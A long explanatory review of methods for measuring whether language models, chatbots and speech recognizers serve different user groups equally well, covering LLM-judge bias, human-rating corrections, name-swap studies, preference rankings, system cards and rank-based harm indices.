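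These percentages aren't directly comparable because they come from different formulas. The first is accuracy, the second is one minus the variance of accuracy across languages, and the third is one minus the average difference in accuracy between a standard variety and its dialects. A model that was 40% accurate in one language and 60% in another would have a variance of 0.01, and therefore a consistency score of 99%. The third score is the most useful here. For the model NeMo, it implies an average difference of 4 percentage points across English dialects, 12.5 across Finnish dialects and 14 between the Latvian varieties.

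Faisal and colleagues averaged absolute differences, so their score doesn't show whether the dialects fared worse. Often they didn't, and Phi-3 scored highest on the standard variety in only two of the ten language groups. The human ratings also came from the English originals, so if a translation softened an insult, a model that rated it as milder would be counted as wrong.

Oh and colleagues go further and call LLM judges unreliable for scoring text that a model writes in a dialect, because models know too little about dialects and make things up even when asked a simple yes-or-no question. Their benchmark supports the first reason. When asked which of nine varieties of English a conversation was in, the best models were right only about 70% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 recognized Canadian English in 33% of cases and mistook it for American English in 31%.

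They still used three judges, for spelling, vocabulary and grammar, to compare models roughly, and found another flaw. The judges could give no score to a reply that contained no relevant features, and the calculation then dropped that reply. This tended to happen when a small model answered in Tagalog instead of Philippine English, or repeated nonsense. The averages for the weakest models therefore left out some of their worst replies. As with dropped refusals, this could hide a gap between user groups.

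### When human raters have the same bias

Researchers usually check a metric against human ratings, but raters can mark a group down for the same reasons the metric does. Mire and colleagues cite research in which labellers were more likely to label AAE tweets "offensive" than other tweets, and their own attitudes influenced their decisions. A reward model trained on such judgements would agree with the raters even where they were wrong.

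The clearest recent evidence comes from speech. In *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026), native speakers of English and of Japanese rated synthetic English speech. Both groups gave lower ratings to speech with a Japanese accent than to speech with a native accent, so recruiting raters who share the speaker's background did not remove the difference. When the researchers asked them to rate "human-likeness" instead of "naturalness", ratings generally rose for the Japanese accent and fell for the native one, so some of the original difference probably came from listeners who took "natural" to mean "native".

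Raters can also favour their own group. In *CodecMOS-Accent* (2026), listeners with different English accents rated recordings. For real speech, they gave speakers who shared their accent higher scores for similarity but not for naturalness. When the analysis included synthetic speech, the naturalness scores showed a preference too. Such a preference adds to group A's lead if all the raters come from group A, but cancels out if each group rates its own replies and the preference is equally strong in both groups.

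These studies concern how speech sounds, not whether an answer helps. Raters can recognize a dialect in a written reply, but not an accent. To check for dialect bias, researchers can show raters the same content in both dialects at different times and compare their scores.

### Hiding identity, swapping order and adding judges

The simplest remedy is to withhold the user's identity from the judge. *Visual Interference in Speech Evaluation* (2026) reports two effects that removing the speaker's picture would eliminate. Models received identical native speech with pictures of different speakers. In English, most of the closed models reported a foreign accent when the picture showed an Asian speaker. In Korean, the same models rated speakers as more competent when the voice came with a picture, and the increase was largest for White and Black speakers.

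Hiding identity from the judge works well for names, pictures and statements like "I am a senior citizen", but it doesn't help the judge detect differences between replies. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues hid the speakers' accents from their judge, and its rankings still didn't reflect some differences that human raters noticed.

A dialect is harder to hide because it is part of the text. The office could give the judge a neutral summary of each request, so that it doesn't deduct points for the way group B writes. It could also translate the replies into standard English, but the translator may fix mistakes or remove a tone that users disliked, so Yin told the translating model to preserve every error. Sometimes the judge can't score a reply properly without the user's identity, as with the question about registering for the draft.

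When a judge compares two replies side by side, evaluators usually run the comparison twice, reversing the order the second time. Suppose group A's reply is better by d, the judge adds b to whichever reply comes first, and it deducts c for dialect, which only group B's reply contains. The judge's margin in favour of A is d + b + c when A comes first and d − b + c when B does. The average is d + c, so swapping the order removes the effect of position but not the dialect penalty. Yin swapped the order in every comparison, and the judges were still less accurate in Chinese.

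Using several judges helps if their errors differ, but averaging their scores does not remove a bias they share. If five judges deduct 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 points for dialect, their average still deducts 0.2. The studies above suggest that shared errors are likely, since all 17 reward models were less accurate in AAE and all four of Yin's judges were most accurate in English. Fu and Liu report that combining judges makes verdicts more consistent across languages, but they also note that consistent verdicts can all be wrong.

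### Checking and correcting the judge with human ratings

Papers often defend a judge by reporting its correlation with human ratings, but this correlation is nearly useless for detecting bias between groups. Suppose replies to groups A and B have the same average true quality, and the judge scores every reply correctly except that it deducts 0.2 points from each reply to group B. The measured gap of 0.2 points is then entirely due to the judge's bias. Yet the judge's scores correlate perfectly with true quality within each group, and the correlation across both groups is still 0.99 if true quality has a standard deviation of 0.8.

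Evaluators should instead compare the average difference between human and judge scores in each group. If the judge's scores correlate at 0.8 with the human scores and have the same spread, the office would need human ratings for about 100 replies from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.2-point bias, and about 400 from each to have the same chance of detecting a 0.1-point bias.

The same ratings can correct the gap. For each group, the office takes the judge's average over a large set of replies, then adds the average difference between human and judge scores in a smaller random sample:

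corrected mean = mean judge score (large set) + mean of (human score − judge score) (small sample).

The judge's average error is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out however biased the judge is. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine learning researchers call a version of it prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the judge scores 3,000 replies from each group, averaging 4.1 for group A and 3.9 for group B, and people rate another 200 from each. The human ratings match the judge's on average for group A and are 0.2 points higher for group B. The corrected gap is 0.2 − 0.2 = 0, with a margin of error of about 0.11. The human ratings alone would give a margin of 0.16, and the office would need about 430 of them per group to match the corrected estimate's margin.

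The benefit of the correction depends on how closely the judge's scores correlate with the human ratings. If the two have equal spreads and their correlation is below 0.5, the correction makes the estimate noisier than the human ratings alone. A common refinement gives the judge's scores less weight when the correlation is low.

Each group also needs its own correction. If the office pooled its 400 human ratings, it would find an average difference of 0.1, add that to both groups' scores and still report a gap of 0.2. Separate corrections are difficult for small groups, which may not have 200 replies to rate. The sample must also be random, since people who rate only doubtful-looking replies will find more errors than usual. A new version of the judge or the assistant requires new ratings, because either change can alter the size of the error.

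The result is fair only if the raters are. If they also deduct 0.15 points for dialect, the corrected gap will settle at 0.15 instead of zero. The office can reduce this risk by asking narrower questions, which raters can answer correctly even if they dislike a dialect. Examples are whether the reply gives the right deadline and whether the sender could act on it without calling the office. Questions about tone and respect can't be narrowed this way, and the best available raters for those are probably the users who receive the replies.

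## Studies of real users and deployed chatbots

The tests described so far mostly used questions from researchers or benchmarks and represented users only by a name, a sentence or an accent in the prompt. Real requests are messier. In a public collection of chats, one person typed "RRSO is what" and another "I are to finish this. Give me grammar mistake". Real requests also differ in subject from many fairness tests. Eloundou and colleagues mixed 18,900 prompts about decisions such as loan approvals with as many real ChatGPT requests, and a clustering algorithm separated the two kinds almost perfectly (99.7%). A gap on the decision prompts is therefore weak evidence about real requests.

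Using real data has two drawbacks. User groups ask for different things, which can create or hide a performance gap, and evaluators often don't know which group a user belongs to.

### Unknown and inferred identities

An evaluator can ask users which group they belong to, infer it, or assign it in an experiment. Asking usually gives the best labels, but some users decline, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. Inferring the group from a name or a way of writing covers more users but mislabels some of them.

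If these errors have nothing to do with how well the model serves people, they shrink the gap. Let a be the share of users labelled A who really belong to A, and b the equivalent share for B. Then

measured gap = (a + b − 1) × true gap.

If 80% of the benefits office's labels were right for each group, its six-point accuracy gap would appear as 3.6 points (0.6 × 6).

Errors in inferring a user's group can enlarge the measured gap instead if they are related to how well the assistant serves that user. Suppose the assistant is 90% accurate on messages in standard English and 78% accurate on messages in dialect. Everyone in group A and half of group B write in standard English, so accuracy is 90% for A and 84% for B. An evaluator who infers the group from dialect will count half of group B as members of A and find a gap of 12 points. This is the gap between standard English and dialect, and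 it is twice the 6-point gap between the groups.

### An early gap in speech recognition

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested speech recognition systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black people from three places in the eastern United States and 42 white people from two places in California. The researchers matched the recordings by length and by the speaker's age and gender, which left 2,141 snippets from each group.

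They compared each machine transcript with a human one using the word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I)/N,

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words, and N is the number of words in the human transcript. This measure has features of both bias scores, since the output is generated text but the human transcript serves as ground truth.

The average word error rate (WER) was 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers. Every system made more errors for Black speakers, including the best, Microsoft's (0.27 and 0.15), and the worst, Apple's (0.45 and 0.23). The WER exceeded 0.5, a level at which a transcript could be considered useless, for 23% of the snippets from Black speakers and 1.6% of those from white speakers.

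The 16-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The published standard errors seem to treat the snippets as independent, although each speaker supplied dozens. But even if error rates were correlated at 0.3 across a speaker's snippets, the margin of error on the gap would be only about 3 points.

To find the cause, Koenecke and colleagues compared 206 short phrases that Black and white speakers had said in identical words, such as "and then a lot of the". The average WER across the five systems was 0.19 for Black speakers and 0.10 for white speakers. The researchers call this gap equally large, which is true of the ratio, still about two to one, but the difference fell from 16 points to 10. Because the words were the same, they attributed the gap to pronunciation and rhythm rather than to grammar or vocabulary.

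The gap also varied with dialect. Black speakers in Rochester, New York, used the fewest features of African American English, and their median WER was 0.20, close to the 0.18 for white speakers in Sacramento. Black speakers in Princeville, North Carolina, used the most, and their median WER was 0.38. Region and recording conditions may also have contributed, since the study had no Black speakers from California and the Princeville interviews were on cassette tape.

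These error rates come from systems that are now old. A follow-up study by Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that speech-recognition errors made African American users feel othered, an effect that error rates don't measure.

### ChatGPT requests replayed under other names

Most chatbot requests have no reference answer comparable to a human transcript, so Eloundou and colleagues used a language model to score ChatGPT's replies. The study assigned identities to users instead of finding out who they were. The researchers took 1.1 million distinct English prompts that paying users had sent up to January 2024, removed personal information, and generated new replies as if the user had a different first name. They used only the first message of each chat because a different reply could have changed what the user wrote next.

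The researchers compared genders using 30 names that are common in the United States, and races using another 320 names typical of Asian, Black, Hispanic and White men and women. They gave ChatGPT each name through either Memory or Custom Instructions, two features that store information about users. The prompts included 66 common tasks, such as writing a cover letter or debugging code. These tasks make up only about a third of ChatGPT requests, so the researchers also drew a random sample of 100,000 from all requests.

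GPT-4o rated the replies to this random sample from 1 to 5 on nine criteria: overall quality, relevance, accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness, tone and politeness, engagement, and ethical considerations. Comparing the average ratings between groups gives nine generative bias scores. The paper reports quality results for GPT-4o mini. Every difference between male and female names was below 0.1%, the largest difference between races was 0.15%, and none was statistically significant.

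A lack of data does not explain this null result. On a five-point scale, 0.15% is less than 0.01 points. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 0.8, a sample of 100,000 would give a margin of error of about 0.007 points, even without pairing. The average gap would pass an equivalence test with any sensible equivalence margin.

An average over all requests can still hide a gap in one task. If replies to women were 0.2 points worse in a task that accounts for 1% of requests, the overall gap would be 0.002 points. The result also depends on GPT-4o's judgments, which the study compared with people's on stereotypes and two features of style, but not on the nine quality criteria.

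GPT-4o detected small differences in style. It rated the reply to the female name as simpler in language in 52.1% of pairs, where 50% would mean no difference. Its ratings of simplicity correlated only 0.48 with people's, so users may not notice this difference.

### Why the stereotype measure subtracts chance

The study's main measure concerns harmful stereotypes. In the example with educational and engineering projects, let p be the chance that a reply to a male name suggests engineering, and q the chance for a female name. If the researchers draw one reply for each, the man gets engineering and the woman gets education with probability p(1 − q), which is the forward rate. The opposite happens with probability q(1 − p), the reverse rate. The net rate is

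p(1 − q) − q(1 − p) = p − q.

If both chances are 50%, a quarter of the pairs will fit the stereotype by luck (the forward rate) and another quarter will reverse it (the reverse rate), so the net rate is zero. If p rises to 55% and the other chance stays at 50%, the forward rate is 27.5%, the reverse rate is 22.5% and the net rate is 5%. A flip rate adds the forward and reverse rates instead of subtracting one from the other, so it would be 50% in both cases.

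The judge had to decide whether giving one reply to a woman and the other to a man would be a harmful stereotype, and if so, which reply would go to whom. The researchers did not tell the judge which name had produced which reply. When they had done so earlier, it had labelled almost any difference a harmful stereotype, often even after they swapped the names.

The net rate for gender was below 0.1% on random requests. It was highest in open-ended tasks, especially writing stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo exceeded 2%. The other five models stayed below 1% on every task. Rates for race were generally lower than those for gender, with exceptions such as restaurant recommendations. Reinforcement learning, a late stage of training that rewards preferred replies, seems to have lowered the rates. Across 19 tasks, four models had rates roughly 3 to 12 times as high before this stage as after it.

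Eloundou and colleagues then asked people to assess about 50 pairs of replies for each comparison. The correlation between the judge and the average person was 0.86 for gender, 0.75 for Asian–White comparisons, 0.67 for Black–White and 0.34 for Hispanic–White. The low rates for race are therefore less trustworthy than the low rates for gender.

Even the correlation of 0.86 probably overstates how well the judge and people agree on ordinary chats. The researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of ratings, which raises a correlation, whereas nearly all ordinary pairs are close to zero. The judge also sometimes gave much higher stereotype scores than people did. On a scale from −1 to 1, it gave 0.94 to a pair of similar biographies of a book lover, one using "her" and the other "he", while people gave the pair 0.10.

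A stereotype can also make an answer worse. When a user called Stephanie asked "RRSO is what", ChatGPT explained that it is an operation to remove the ovaries and fallopian tubes. When a user called Robert asked the same question, it gave a list of guesses, including "Regional Radiation Safety Officer". If Robert was asking about a relative's surgery, the reply was useless to him. The net rate counts this pair as a harmful stereotype, but doesn't record that Robert got a worse answer.

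### What a test of first names leaves out

Changing the name keeps the topic and the style of each request fixed, although real groups may differ in both. Let q(n, x) be the average quality of replies to request x from a user with name n, where a is a typical name in group A and b a typical name in group B. The gap that the two groups experience is then the sum of two parts:

- the average of q(a, x) − q(b, x) over group A's requests, which is the effect of the name
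- the average of q(b, x) over group A's requests minus its average over group B's, which is the effect of asking for different things or in different ways.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated the effect of the name, averaged over everyone's requests. Suppose the benefits assistant ignores names but writes replies that are 0.2 points worse whenever a message is in group B's dialect. A name test would show no gap, even if everyone in group B wrote in that dialect. Van Koevering and Field found a similar pattern in workplace writing, where style affected the replies but names hardly did.

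The study has other limits, most of which its authors acknowledge. It covers only English text, two genders and mostly American names, and excludes later turns in a conversation. ChatGPT had access to the user's name in only about 15% of chats at the time. The quality result is therefore good evidence that a first name made no difference to the average quality of GPT-4o mini's first replies, but it is not evidence that ChatGPT served men and women, or Black and white users, equally well.

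### Fixed questions after real conversations

*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) kept the question fixed and used real conversations as the cue to who was asking. The conversations came from PRISM, a public dataset of 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and 21 language models, in which the participants reported their own gender, ethnicity, age and other traits. The researchers placed each conversation before each test question, as if the same person had gone on to ask it. The questions covered medical advice, legal rights, eligibility for government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered yes or no, or gave a salary.

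The sensitivity score is the percentage of questions on which a model's answers differ significantly between a group and a reference group. Llama 3's score on medical questions was just under 50% for Black users compared with white users, and some other scores exceeded 50%.

This does not mean that half of the answers changed, because for yes-or-no questions the researchers compared the probability of a "yes", and with thousands of conversations even a small shift can be significant. They also chose the medical and legal questions on which each model was least certain, so the scores for those topics are probably higher than for typical questions. Even if identity had no effect, about 5% of the questions would pass the significance test.

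A second measure, the bias score, shows whether answers shift in a consistent direction across the questions on a topic. For gender and ethnicity, the charted shifts in yes-or-no answers are roughly 0.1 or less in log-odds, which would move a 50% chance of a "yes" to at most about 52.5%. The largest difference in recommended salaries was just over $400. Shifts on individual questions can be larger, because opposite shifts partly cancel out across a topic.

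Kearney and colleagues tested whether the answers were consistent, not whether they were correct, so neither measure is an accuracy gap. Both models were less likely to tell women than men that they were eligible for benefits. Suppose women are two percentage points less likely to be told "eligible" on every question, and "eligible" is the right answer to half of them. Accuracy for women is then two points lower on that half and two points higher on the other. These differences cancel out, so the discriminative bias score is zero, even though the sensitivity score could be 100% and more women would miss out on benefits they are entitled to.

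On medical questions, it is even less clear who is worse off, because whether advice to see a doctor is better or worse service depends on whether the symptoms need one. Both models tended to give this advice more often to non-white users than to white users, except for users of mixed ethnicity, and less often to older users than to younger ones.

It is also unclear whether the models responded to how people talk, as the title suggests, or to what they said. The conversations differ in topic as well as style, and some participants may have stated their identity outright. In PRISM, some participants were asked to talk about their values or something controversial. The researchers controlled for this type of instruction, but not for the topics people then chose. Most of the Black participants were from Africa, so the results for Black users may not apply to Black Americans.

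### Asking users which model they prefer

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom for HUMAINE, a project described in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*. Participants chose their own topics and sent each message to two anonymous models at once. After at least three turns, they said which model was better overall and on four specific qualities, or declared a tie. The study covered 28 models and compared users by age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

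Rankings varied most by age. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places, compared with 1.3 for ethnic groups and 1.5 for political groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first in the US and second in the UK among people aged 18 to 34, but fifth and tenth among those aged 55 and over. Ranks can exaggerate such differences, because many of the lower-ranked models had such similar scores that a small change could move them several places.

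These preferences can't show whether a model serves older people worse than younger people. Petrova and colleagues gave each model i a skill θ_i for each group of users. The chance that users prefer model i to model j depends only on the difference

η = θ_i − θ_j

and on how often people declare a tie. If every model were equally worse for older users, each θ would fall by the same amount and η would not change. The rankings would then be identical for old and young, despite a real performance gap.

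Preference can also differ from quality because users don't notice every error. The researchers classed 71.5% of the conversations as seeking information, and someone who asks a question may be unable to tell that a confident answer is wrong. Petrova and colleagues cite research in which human raters gave too little weight to factual errors and favoured assertive answers. If the benefits assistant kindly but wrongly tells an applicant that she is not eligible, she may leave satisfied. For tone and ease of use, though, the user's own opinion is probably the best evidence.

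Comparisons are less informative for qualities that users find hard to compare. Participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% on the overall winner. Differences in what the age groups asked for are a further problem, since they may partly explain why the groups preferred different models.

### What developers report in system cards

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a document reporting the developer's tests of a new model, includes a shortened version of the name test. In each of more than 600 prompts, the user gives a name and then makes a request such as "Write a fairytale". GPT-4o rates the differences between replies to male and female names for harmful stereotypes. The reported result covers stereotyping by gender, but not race or the quality of the replies.

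OpenAI chose prompts that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, which makes comparisons with newer models hard to interpret. Some of those prompts will have exposed weaknesses specific to GPT-4o mini, so a new model with just as many weaknesses elsewhere would look less biased on this test. OpenAI also divides the result by ten because it considers the prompts about ten times as difficult as ordinary ones, but that ratio may be different for another model.

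The system card for ChatGPT agent, a 2025 product, comes closer to a discriminative bias score. OpenAI used a language model to translate questions from fields such as science, law and engineering into several languages, then reported accuracy for each language. Every language therefore gets the same questions, but translation errors can lower accuracy, and the translated questions may differ from what speakers of each language would write themselves. The card's other fairness test, BBQ, concerns stereotypes about people mentioned in the text.

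OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports separate safety scores for users under 18 in six categories, including self-harm and eating disorders. These scores measure how well the model follows stricter rules for teenagers. Because the model is supposed to treat teenagers differently, the scores provide little evidence of whether teenagers get worse help with ordinary requests.

### Who can run such studies

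Outside researchers can't repeat this work exactly because the ChatGPT requests that OpenAI can replay are private and can't be published. Eloundou and colleagues did publish instructions that let others imitate Custom Instructions. Outsiders can't fully imitate Memory, though, and stereotype rates were about twice as high when the name came from Memory than when it came from Custom Instructions. An outside test could therefore follow the published method closely and still find a smaller effect than users experience.

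Outside researchers can use public chats, as Eloundou and colleagues did for their comparison with human judges, or recruit people who report their own identity, as in PRISM and HUMAINE. Recruitment lets researchers know each user's group, but people paid to chat may ask for different things than they would at home or at work.

*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) divides responsibility for fairness between model providers and the organisations that deploy the models. It recommends that providers study how their development decisions affect fairness and disclose whom they serve, or at least release enough information for others to do the research. Because deployers are closer to the users, it recommends that they evaluate fairness in their own setting and disclose how they personalise the service.

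As a deployer, the benefits office has a record of what happened after people used the assistant, which OpenAI lacks for most chats. The office could ask a random sample of applicants which group they belong to, have independent experts check whether each was eligible, and compare the assistant's error rates across groups on the messages those applicants sent.

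## Whether the two scores agree and whether they predict harm

The benefits office can find out whether an eligible applicant got the money, but most evaluators have only a score. They need to know whether the groups that get less accurate answers usually get lower-quality ones too, and whether either gap predicts what happens to users.

### The two scores side by side

In the table, a false positive is a measured gap between groups that get equally good service, and a false negative is a real gap that the score misses.

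| | Discriminative score (accuracy) | Generative score (quality) |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability | High for marking, since the same answer always gets the same mark. Noise comes from the choice of questions and the model's random answers. | Lower, because the judge, the rubric and the wording of the reply add noise. |
| Validity | Good for correctness if the answer key is right. Says nothing about tone or usefulness. | Can cover whatever users care about, but only if the judge is equally reliable for each group. |
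| Coverage of real use | Tasks with a fixed answer, a small part of what people ask chatbots. | Most requests, including letters and advice. |
| Cost | The answer key takes work once. Marking is then almost free. | LLM judges are cheap, but each new judge or model needs fresh human ratings as a check. |
| Typical false positive | One group brings harder cases. | The judge marks down a dialect or a style. |
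| Typical false negative | Opposite kinds of error cancel out, or the questions are too easy. | The judge misses a factual error in a fluent reply, or gives nearly every reply the same score. |

Some designs fall between accuracy-based and quality-based scoring. The election test scored free-text answers against a list of facts, which gave it much of the reliability of an answer key while using questions that voters ask. But someone had to write the list for every question and every state.

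### Both kinds of measure on the same models

*Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers and explanations that models give when questions are written in standard English and in African American English (AAE). It covers seven models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.1 8B, and uses 2,850 MMLU questions and 1,333 logic questions. A language model rewrote the questions in AAE, following rules for 11 grammatical features. AAE speakers rated its AAE sentences 7.97 out of 10 for realism.

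All seven models were less accurate in AAE, and the drop was significant for six. The average gap was 11.0 percentage points in social science, 10.3 in the humanities, 7.3 in science and technology, and 3.8 on the logic questions. In social science, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 71.1%.

These gaps are mostly larger than the 6.8-point gap on ReDial, whose questions people rewrote by hand. The automatic rewriting may explain part of the difference. When the researchers converted the AAE questions back to standard English, they found 93.7% equivalence in meaning. If this means that 6.3% of the questions lost their meaning, and GPT-4 could only guess at those, the loss would account for about 3.6 points of its 10.7-point gap across all MMLU subjects.

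The explanations differed too. Those for AAE questions were easier to read, scoring 4.6 to 11.2 points higher on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and is based on word and sentence length. They also contained more pronouns and more positive and social words, while explanations for standard English questions sounded more certain.

A student may learn more from a plain explanation, although the researchers worry that easier text is a sign of oversimplification. The readability gap is therefore a difference in style rather than a generative bias score, but it can still show whether a gap in the answers comes with a gap in the readability of the surrounding text.

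Across the seven models, a larger accuracy gap on MMLU tends to go with a larger readability gap. The correlation in the published figures is 0.78, but with so few models the 95% interval is very wide, from about 0.07 to 0.97.

The two gaps responded differently when Zhou, Wan and colleagues tried to reduce them by changing GPT-4's prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy gap (points) | Readability gap (points) |
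|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Answer as an expert teacher | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Recognize the dialect | 6.9 | 7.6 |
| Attend to readability | 9.9 | 2.7 |
| Several of these combined | 4.8 | 2.5 |

Asking GPT-4 to recognize the dialect cut the accuracy gap by more than a third but hardly changed the readability gap. The instruction about readability reduced the readability gap but hardly changed the accuracy gap. A developer who tracked only one gap could believe that a remedy had worked while the other gap remained. The readability gap closed mainly because the explanations for AAE questions became harder to read (their score fell from 48.5 to 41.2), so the change may not have helped anyone.

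### Disagreement between two accuracy scores

Scores can conflict even when they all use the same answer key. In 2021, Czarnowska and colleagues tested the metrics from their survey on three models built on RoBERTa, a small language model of the time. Two of the models classified the sentiment of sentences such as "I liked that {identity} writer", filled in with different identities. The groups compared were therefore people mentioned in the text, not users of the models.

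The choice of error rate could change whether a model appeared biased. For sentences that mentioned cisgender people, one model's false negative rate was clearly different from its overall false negative rate, but its false positive rate showed no difference. The model was misreading positive sentences about this group as negative, and an evaluator who checked only false positives would have reported no bias.

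Some of the disagreement came from faulty arithmetic. Two widely used metrics add up the gaps for all groups without dividing by the number of groups, so testing more groups makes a model look worse. A third adds up the gaps between all pairs of groups but divides by the number of groups rather than the number of pairs. The study's eight gender groups form 28 pairs, so this score is 3.5 times the average gap.

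Czarnowska and colleagues advise against reporting every available metric and suggest choosing which error rate to measure by the consequences of each error. In sentiment analysis, misreading positive sentences about a group as negative can reinforce a stereotype, so false negatives matter more. In criminal convictions, false positives do more damage. To follow this advice, an evaluator must already know which errors hurt people.

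### When the average points the wrong way

Evaluators often assume that a performance gap leads to harm. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022), for example, acknowledges that benchmarks of performance gaps don't directly measure real outcomes, but notes that they are easier to build and that one might expect the gaps to lead to harm later.

*The Mismeasure of Man and Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) tested whether bias scores predict harm in decisions about who gets something scarce. Suppose the benefits office has three hardship grants, and the assistant scores eight applicants from 0 to 100. Group A's applicants get 98, 97, 96 and 49, and group B's get 95, 94, 93 and 90. Group B has the higher average, 93 against 85, but group A gets all three grants because its applicants have the three highest scores.

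The study's rank-based index, called RABBI, compares every member of one group with every member of the other:

R = (pairs that A wins − pairs that B wins) / number of pairs.

Group A's top three applicants each beat all four from group B, for 12 wins, and its fourth applicant loses to all four. R is therefore (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5 in favour of group A, which is consistent with who gets the grants.

Chen and colleagues had ten models score invented résumés for four jobs. Each round had eight candidates, one for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups, and the top scorers won places. With two places per round, Llama 2 7B gave Black and Hispanic men higher average scores than white men, but white men won places 7% more often than Black men and 3% more often than Hispanic men.

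Across all models and jobs, the average gap had a correlation of only 0.13 with the gap in selection rates, compared with 0.86 for the rank index. When the models graded essays by native and non-native speakers of English, the correlation for the average gap was much higher, at 0.89, compared with 0.94 for the index.

*Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2024), a revised version of the study, suggests why. The essay scores were fairly symmetrical, but most résumé scores were high and a few were extremely low. Those few pull down a group's average without affecting who comes first, as the 49 did in the example. The average gap also did well on résumés (0.85) when the original study had the models compare candidates in pairs, because no single comparison can count for more than another. The average gap therefore fails specifically when scores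 are skewed, though résumé screening is a likely use for such models.

The index predicts selection partly because both depend only on rank, but it can still fail. If group A's scores were 99, 50, 49 and 48, R would be −0.5, yet group A would win if there were only one grant. An evaluator who knows the number of places should calculate the selection rates directly.

Averages can mislead in a similar way for chatbots when harm depends on a threshold, such as whether a reply is good enough to act on, even though users don't usually compete for a fixed number of good replies.

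### Short tests and realistic tasks

A score can also fail to predict harm because the test doesn't resemble how people use the model. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2025) compared a short test of gender stereotypes with three longer writing tasks, which they call RUTEd ("Realistic Use and Tangible Effects") evaluations.

In the short test, the model reads a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers record how likely the next word is to be male ("he", "his") or female. In the longer tasks, the model writes a bedtime story about a child who grows up to be an accountant, a profile of an imaginary accountant for product research, or a paragraph for someone learning English. The researchers then check the character's gender. They used 40 occupations and three scores, which measure how far the results are from an even split, how much they lean towards men,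 and how closely they match stereotypes.

If the short test were a good substitute, it would rank models in roughly the same order as the longer tasks. The table gives the rank correlations.

| | Distance from an even split | Tendency towards men | Agreement with stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedtime stories | −0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| Product research | −0.25 | 0.54 | −0.36 |
| English lessons | 0.18 | −0.39 | 0.54 |

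The average correlation is 0.12. The longer tasks didn't predict each other either, with average correlations of 0.04, 0.06 and 0.18. When the researchers used the short test to pick the least biased of seven models, they picked the wrong one in all nine comparisons.

This evidence is limited by the small number of models. With seven models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant, and the highest value in the table, 0.57, is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.9. Picking a model at random would also fail in all nine comparisons about a quarter of the time, if the comparisons were independent. The study therefore shows, as Lum, Anthis and colleagues put it, that the short test has not been established as a substitute, but not that the two are unrelated.

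Noise in the scores could also hide a real relationship. If r₁ and r₂ are the reliabilities of two scores, meaning the share of each score's variance that reflects true differences between models, then

observed correlation = true correlation × √(r₁ × r₂).

If both scores had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.8 would appear as 0.4. Results from the short test varied more with the wording of the prompt than results from the longer tasks. But the researchers averaged over ten wordings for the Llama 2 models and still found low correlations.

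All these tasks measure stereotypes in text, not how well a model serves its users, so the result applies to performance gaps only by analogy. The researchers didn't measure any effect on children, product designers or language learners, and they call for research with human subjects that would measure this.

### Counting a gap in money

Even when harm is measured in dollars, the gap between groups depends on who counts in the average. Dollars seem like a natural way to connect a score to its consequences because they give more weight to costlier errors. In the version of the benefits example where the assistant has the same error rates for both groups, it wrongly refuses 5 of group A's 100 eligible people and 2 of group B's 40. Suppose each of them loses $1,500 before an appeal succeeds. The average loss per sender is $50 in group A and $20 in group B, although accuracy is six points higher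 for group A. The average loss per eligible person is $75 in both groups.

Financial advice is the best-studied case. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 US adults to write prompts describing their finances and asking how much to spend and how to invest. GPT-5.2 answered them, and a second language model turned its advice into numbers. The researchers then simulated people who followed the advice every year, through job losses and changing markets. They put each simulated person's age, income and savings into the prompt, so differences in simulated wealth between the groups who wrote the prompts came from the advice.

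Average wealth at age 60 was about 5% higher with prompts written by men than with those written by women. It was also about 5% higher for people with more financial knowledge and for people who had used AI for financial guidance before. Women and people with less financial knowledge were advised to put a smaller proportion of their savings in shares, and people new to AI were advised to save less.

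To find the cause of the gender gap, the researchers took prompts that didn't reveal the writer's gender and added labels at random, such as "I am a man." About two thirds of the gap in the recommended share of diversified stock funds remained when men's and women's prompts carried the same label, so that part came from what they wrote. The other third came from the label. Labels for race had essentially no effect.

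This design measures both parts of the gap that users experience, whereas OpenAI's name test measured only the effect of the name. Here, a test of labels alone would have missed most of the gap. If the wealth gap divides in the same way, the label accounts for a difference of less than 2% in wealth at 60.

Measuring differences in money lets a simulation show how a seemingly trivial difference in one reply builds up over decades. The simulation can also compare the advice with what people do without it. Following GPT-5.2 would move most of the respondents, women included, closer to what economic theory recommends, which a gap between groups doesn't show.

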